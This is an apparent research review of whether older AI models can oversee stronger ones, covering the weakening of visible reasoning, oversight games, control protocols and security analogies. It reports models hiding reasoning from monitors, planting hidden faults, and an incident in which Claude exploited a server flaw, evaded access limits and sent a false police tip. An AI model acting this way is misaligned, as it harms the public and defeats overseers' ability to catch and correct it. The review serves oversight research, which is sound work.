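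Seeing the newer model's steps is especially useful to a weaker overseer, because it can follow steps it could not have worked out, much as a student can follow a proof they could not have discovered. If the newer model leaves the steps out, the overseer has to redo the work or judge only the result, and a wrong result can look right, as when a faulty patch passes every test.

Newer models are increasingly able to leave out the steps. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

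*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), reports AISI's measurements of how hard a maths problem each model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best of the models AISI had tested earlier managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. The 6-minute limit doesn't apply when an older overseer checks an answer, because it can write out its own working, but it would have to reconstruct much more of the working itself.

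AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep doing this over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI had described models' surprisingly poor performance on a similar test as good news in March 2026. AISI's tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

### Why the reasoning is disappearing

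OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links the change to *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it predicts text by its *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely words. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. Some changes to a model's design also improve this ability.

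If this is right, ordinary progress causes the problem, because developers lower perplexity to make models more capable. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that OpenAI acknowledges Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says this was not intentional. OpenAI disputes a press report that a new technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent.

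draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity, and wants every leading developer to publish the relationship for its own models. A correlation of this kind doesn't mean that an overseer will miss more. OpenAI itself calls the ability to reason without writing an imperfect proxy for monitorability, because a model that can solve a problem silently may still write its reasoning down.

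Training after pretraining also affects monitorability, but the evidence on how is mixed. In OpenAI's March tests, models became worse at controlling their written reasoning as they received more of this training. Its November study found that reinforcement learning, a common form of such training, can improve that control.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the loss. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made harder to monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. It doesn't train the model against a particular monitor, since doing so could teach the model to fool that monitor. Whether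 the method would work on a model like Astra is an open question.

AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### A fixed level or a fixed distance

A company that uses an older model as an overseer needs to know when to replace it. If oversight requires a fixed level of ability, a model that is good enough today will still be good enough when the models it checks have improved. If the gap in ability between the overseer and those models has to stay within a fixed limit, the company has to keep upgrading the overseer.

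The games that Engels and colleagues ran suggest that either can be true. Let x be the overseer's general ability and d the overseen model's lead, so that the overseen model's ability is x + d. Suppose each point of general ability is worth m game points to the overseer and n to the overseen model. As long as neither side's skill has levelled off, the overseer's advantage in game points is

G − H = c + (m − n)x − nd

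where c is a constant that depends on the game. There are four cases:

| Values | What the overseer needs | Closest game |
|---|---|---|
| n = 0 | A fixed level of ability, whatever the gap | Debate, Wargames |
| n = m | A fixed maximum gap | None of the four |
| n less than m, but above 0 | A limited gap, which can widen as both sides improve | Mafia |
| n greater than m | A gap that shrinks as both sides improve | Backdoor Code |

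Debate and Wargames are the best evidence for a fixed level, because stronger overseen models did little better in them than weaker ones. In Debate, this is probably because a more persuasive model faced an equally persuasive opponent. The low success rates in the table may then be due more to how hard these games are for the overseer than to the size of the gap. But the range of models was narrow, and a model much stronger than GPT-4o might find ways to win that none of the 14 could.

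Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to the payment company's situation, and it looks the least favourable. If its trend continued, the company would have to replace its overseer more and more promptly. However, stronger models did better in that game only because more of their hidden faults worked. When a fault worked, overseers were no more likely to miss it if a stronger model had written it. Once models can produce working faults nearly every time, their advantage might stop growing, and an overseer with a fixed level of ability could be enough. That would apply only to faults as simple as those in the game.

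Other evidence favours limiting the capability gap. In *Co-Supervised Learning*, the PGR fell steadily as the teacher dropped further behind, with no sign of a level at which the teacher was good enough. Although this result is about training, it also measures how useful a weak model's judgement is to a stronger one. Research generally finds that newer models get past monitors or other safeguards more often than older ones, especially when the monitor can't read their reasoning, though the most complicated attempts usually fail.

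The disappearance of written reasoning affects both views. Even if a task needs only a fixed level of ability to oversee, that level rises when the overseer can see less. A model that could check a newer model's payment code by following its reasoning might not be able to check the same code without it. The company may then have to replace an overseer that used to be adequate.

The 25 experts AISI interviewed for its report on the future of oversight also disagreed about whether monitoring actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. If it is, losing the written reasoning matters less, because an overseer can stop a payment to an unknown account without knowing why the model attempted it.

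### Actions that nobody stopped

Experiments measure what an overseer does with the material that researchers give it. In practice, it may never see the important part. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that it should not have done. Anthropic sorts them into four groups:

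- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It got around limits on its own tool for reading web pages.

US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It judged that the real-world impact was minimal and that the behaviour was much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in July and September.

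O'Keefe and Winter (2026) note in *Suspicious Minds* that one of the forms was a false tip to a real police department, and nothing stopped Claude from sending it.

A false police report is not hard to recognise, so even a weak overseer could probably have caught this one by checking the form before Claude sent it. A stronger overseer would have needed to check at that point too.

People can't fill such gaps by reading everything themselves. Mills cites a researcher who investigated another incident, in which an OpenAI model broke into the AI library Hugging Face. The researcher concluded that agents now produce too much activity for people to monitor without more AI. Anthropic responded by reducing what its models could do unobserved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for its internal evaluations,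 so a model in those evaluations can't send a form to the police, however weak its overseer is.

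## How far the security evidence applies to AI oversight

AI oversight differs from software security in several ways, some of which make an older overseer's job easier than the contests suggest and others harder. For example, Anthropic could cut off its models' web access because it controls the computers they use. Companies rarely have that kind of power over the hackers who attack their networks.

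### What the developer controls

*Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, likens the overseen model more to an employee who might abuse their access than to an outside hacker. A developer has more control over a model than an employer has over its staff. The developer decides what the model can reach and can record everything it does, and the model can't meet colleagues outside work to make plans.

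Limiting what a model can reach also limits the useful work it can do. A model that does an engineer's job may need an engineer's access. The payment company's newest model therefore starts with permission to change payment code, a permission that a hacker might spend weeks trying to get. A developer can also be wrong about what it has allowed, as Anthropic was when a configuration error gave Opus 4.6 internet access in January 2026.

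On balance, this difference favours the overseer. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, the small model alias2-mini kept Opus 4.6 out of the simpler networks partly because it controlled every computer, though on one network it did so by making the servers unreachable.

### One chance or many

Security researchers often say that an attacker has to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) adds that defenders have to obey regulations and keep services running. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds a similar imbalance in how researchers judge each other's work. They accept an attack on the basis of one successful case but expect a defence to hold against every attack.

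As Redwood Research points out, a disloyal model has much more to lose from a failed attempt than an outside hacker does. The hacker can try again from another internet address, but the model's developer will be on guard from the first time it notices something. Suppose an overseer has a 10% chance of noticing each harmful act, about the success rate that Engels and colleagues estimated for three of their four oversight games. The chance that it misses all of k acts is 0.9ᵏ, which is 48% for 7 acts and 10% for 22. An overseer that rarely notices a single harmful act could therefore be quite good at catching a model whose plan requires many.

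This calculation assumes that the overseer's chances of catching each act are independent. If the overseer always misses a certain kind of act, much as GPT-5 always failed some of METR's tasks, a model that knows this can repeat that kind of act without being caught. Some harms also take only one act. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* predicts that developers will be able to recognise most of these exceptions in advance and review them more closely.

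Staff also have to believe the overseer's alarms. Suppose the newest model submits 300 harmless changes and one harmful change every working day, and the overseer catches about 10% of the harmful changes and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Over 22 working days, the overseer will raise about two correct alarms and 66 false ones.

Copies of one model probably share the same aims. Redwood notes that it is very unlikely that 90% of a large company's employees are spies, but all the copies of a model could be disloyal. Having one copy review another's work therefore gives little protection against disloyalty, which is a reason to use a separate trusted model. But a developer that catches one copy being disloyal also learns something about the others.

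### Before or after the damage

A defender can search a finished program for as long as it likes before anyone attacks. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when repeated searching is enough. They study attacks on AI systems, but the reasoning fits any fixed list of flaws that meets three conditions:

- In each round of searching, every remaining flaw has at least some chance, ε, of turning up.
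- Every repair works.
- Later changes don't undo earlier repairs.

If there are N flaws and each round has a chance ε of finding each one, the chance that any are left after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 100 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 180 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none are left.

An older model may well fail the first condition. If it can't recognise a particular flaw at all, as may have happened with Opus 4.6 and the OpenBSD flaw in Semgrep's whole-file test, ε is zero and more rounds won't help. The second condition is also doubtful, because many patches pass every test but are still wrong.

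The result is weaker if the list keeps growing. Majumdar and Chavan show that a defender can then eventually deal with each attack and still have at least one uncovered at every moment. Programs that keep gaining new code and models that keep gaining new abilities are closer to this case.

Project Glasswing offers some real-world evidence about searching first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that could not use it. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the Chinese firms, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4%. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting at the time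 of disclosure.

But the number of exploited flaws did not change. If a firm discloses twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number, the share exploited halves. Attackers might not have found the extra flaws for a long time, if ever. The firms also had a better model than most attackers, whereas an older overseer is less capable than the system it oversees.

An overseer has less time to check an agent's actions than to check code. It can read each code change the payment company's newest model writes before the change goes into use, but when the model operates the payment system, the overseer has to judge each payment as it happens or find the bad ones later. Finding them later is good enough only if the company can get the money back. Similarly, in Majumdar and Chavan's simulations, faster repair can shorten a break-in without making one less likely. The evidence from searching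 software for flaws therefore applies better to an overseer that reviews code than to one that supervises an agent at work.

### Proof of a flaw and proof of an intention

Anyone can confirm the flaw in the picture-opening program by opening the file that crashes it, but no single input can show that a model meant harm. For example, a missing check in payment code looks the same whether the newer model forgot it or left it out on purpose.

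The overseer can block the change without knowing whether it was an honest mistake or sabotage, but the company needs to know to decide what to do next. If it was a mistake, the company can fix the code and carry on, but sabotage would mean it had to stop using the model and recheck everything the model had written.

The lack of proof also makes alarms slow to check. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how language models write plausible but false security reports in seconds, while experts spend hours or days reviewing them. Software maintainers can protect themselves by asking for an input that triggers the flaw, but a developer has no equivalent proof to request when an overseer reports that a model seems to be pursuing a hidden aim.

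Proving that a model is safe is harder still. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, proves that no procedure for certifying a model's alignment can have all three of these properties:

- It never certifies a misaligned system.
- It covers every possible input.
- It finishes in a reasonable time (in technical terms, *polynomial* time).

Any two of the properties can be achieved together. For example, a developer could settle for certifying a model's behaviour on a limited set of inputs. The theorem is no reason to think oversight is worse off than security, since nobody can prove in general that a large program has no flaws either. But security has an easy way to prove that something is wrong, and oversight does not.

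### Is checking easier than producing?

Much of the hope for weak overseers depends on work being easier to check than to produce. The clearest example is a proof of vulnerability, which may take hours to find but only seconds to confirm. Describing a flaw in words also helps, as Leike observes in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that confirming a bug a model has pointed out is much easier than finding it yourself.

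Leike also cites peer review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, where writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12. Separate committees still agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper. This agreement shows that the reviewers were responding to something real in the papers, but not that they would have noticed an error an author had tried to hide. Leike accepts that work designed to mislead may be much harder to evaluate.

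The principle fails when the task is to show that a program has no flaws left, because that means ruling out flaws on every possible input. People sometimes defend the principle with a conjecture from computer science, that some problems are hard to solve even though proposed solutions are easy to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* objects that the conjecture only concerns problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder than solving. It is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

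Leike similarly concedes that an overseer can't safely run a program it suspects is dangerous just to see what happens, so rewriting the program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

One reply is that a strict overseer can reject whatever it can't follow. That makes checking easier, but the company loses some of the benefit of a stronger model, whose best work may be the hardest to follow.

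Measurements of whether checking is easier than producing are limited, and not all of them support the principle. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one experiment that found no advantage for checking over producing on a set of factual questions, and another that found tasks where models are better at producing answers than at checking them.

The most relevant measurements for an older overseer come from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), in which 15 models solved problems in maths, general knowledge and reasoning, and then each checked all the others' answers. Checkers usually recognised correct answers, whoever had written them, but how often they caught wrong answers depended on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers from a small Llama model but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models tended to contradict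 themselves or make other obvious slips, while stronger models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it, so the result looked right.

Those two Qwen models come from one family, so shared blind spots could explain part of the drop, but nearly all the checkers showed the same pattern. When the solver was strong, replacing a small checker with GPT-4o barely improved the results. In the Backdoor Code game, by contrast, a working fault was no harder to spot if a stronger model had written it, perhaps because those faults were so simple. Zhou and colleagues' checkers had to judge the answers by reasoning alone. An overseer has a better chance of catching errors on tasks where it can run tests.

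None of these solvers was trying to deceive anyone. The closest evidence on deliberate deception in software is second-hand. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* cites research on attackers who hide new vulnerabilities in supposed bug fixes. Automated defences detected about 62% of these attacks, and attacking cost roughly a thousandth as much as defending.

In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike wrote that he was more optimistic about current models than he had ever been, partly because people can still read and understand what they produce. He considers alignment unsolved for models whose actions people no longer understand. An older model reviewing a much newer one could stop understanding its actions sooner than the best human experts would.

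### Many copies of a cheap model

A developer may be able to afford many copies of an older model for each copy of the newest one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. In their model of software security, a program has N flaws, the attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The flaws each side finds are random and unrelated. The attacker can use any flaw it has found that the defender has not, so as long as A and D are no greater than N, the expected number is

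A × (N − D) / N

The table applies this to a program with 100 flaws. The last column adds an assumption that Garfinkel and Dafoe do not make, that the defender's model can't recognise 30 of the flaws however long it searches.

| Flaws the defender's effort would find | Attacker makes the same effort | Attacker makes twice the effort | Attacker makes twice the effort, and 30 flaws are beyond the defender |
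|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 16 | 20 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

At first, extra investment on both sides helps the attacker, because the two sides find different flaws. Later it helps the defender, who eventually finds every flaw and leaves even an attacker that works twice as hard with nothing to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

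They expect the pattern wherever four conditions hold: (1) full protection at any point defeats an attack there, (2) the defender can eventually protect every point, (3) there are gaps in protection until then, and (4) the attack as a whole succeeds if and only if it succeeds at one or more points. With an older model as the overseer, the second condition is the most likely to fail. In the last column, for example, extra copies stop helping once they have found the 70 flaws the model can recognise.

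Garfinkel and Dafoe's counterexample is a warship that defends itself against missiles by firing missiles of its own. If each defensive missile has a chance P of stopping its target, and every missile that gets through hits the ship, the expected number of hits is

A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A and D are now the numbers of missiles. Doubling both sides doubles the hits. More missiles never help the defender unless it has more for each incoming one, because it can't fill the sky with them.

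Supervising an agent's conduct looks more like the missile case than like searching a finished program, because each new action also has to be checked. If an overseen model takes 100 harmful actions and every action gets two independent checks, each with a 50% chance of catching it, about 25 get through. If the model takes 200 harmful actions and the developer doubles the total number of checks, every action still gets two, and about 50 get through. Five checks per action would cut the original 25 to about 3, but only if the checks were independent, and checks by copies of the same model are not.

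Combining different models may work better. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) combined many weak checkers to pick out a model's correct answers. Models often produce a correct answer that their checkers fail to select, and the method narrowed the gap between producing and selecting correct answers by 14.5% on average. Giving every checker's verdict equal weight was unreliable because some checkers were much more accurate than others.

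Similarity between the two sides also affects security and AI oversight differently. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that a defender benefits if it tends to find the same flaws as the attacker, and suggest that automated tools may make this more likely. An overseer that thinks like the model it oversees might likewise anticipate the model's deliberate tricks, but it would probably share the gaps in knowledge that cause the model's honest mistakes.

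### Which contest findings carry over

Attackers and defenders in software security need many of the same skills. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that both have to discover vulnerabilities. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) concludes from this that defensive ability will keep pace with offensive ability as models improve. That is true only of defenders who keep upgrading, and a developer who uses an older overseer deliberately delays upgrading it. An overseer also does a different job from the model it oversees, so ranking systems by how well they find flaws may give a different order from ranking them by judgement.

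| Contest finding | Does it apply to oversight? |
|---|---|
| Reviewing a short change is easier than searching a whole program | Yes, if the danger is in or near the change |
| Different systems miss different flaws | Yes, though less so for models from one family |
| Many repairs that pass every automatic test are wrong | Yes, for any overseer that relies on such tests |
| Breakdowns cost some teams more than weak techniques did | Yes |
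| Defending against everything can cost more than it saves | Partly, because one missed act could cost far more than a contest penalty |
| Waiting for the first attack before patching pays off | No, if the first harmful act is serious and irreversible |
| Systems found 86% of the planted flaws | No, because nobody had written those flaws to get past the systems |

The contests did not test several conditions that matter for AI oversight. No AI Cyber Challenge system faced flaws that a stronger model had written to evade it. Neither of DARPA's contests kept one defender unchanged while its opponents improved from year to year, which is the situation an older overseer faces. Every team could also assume that its own system was not working against it.
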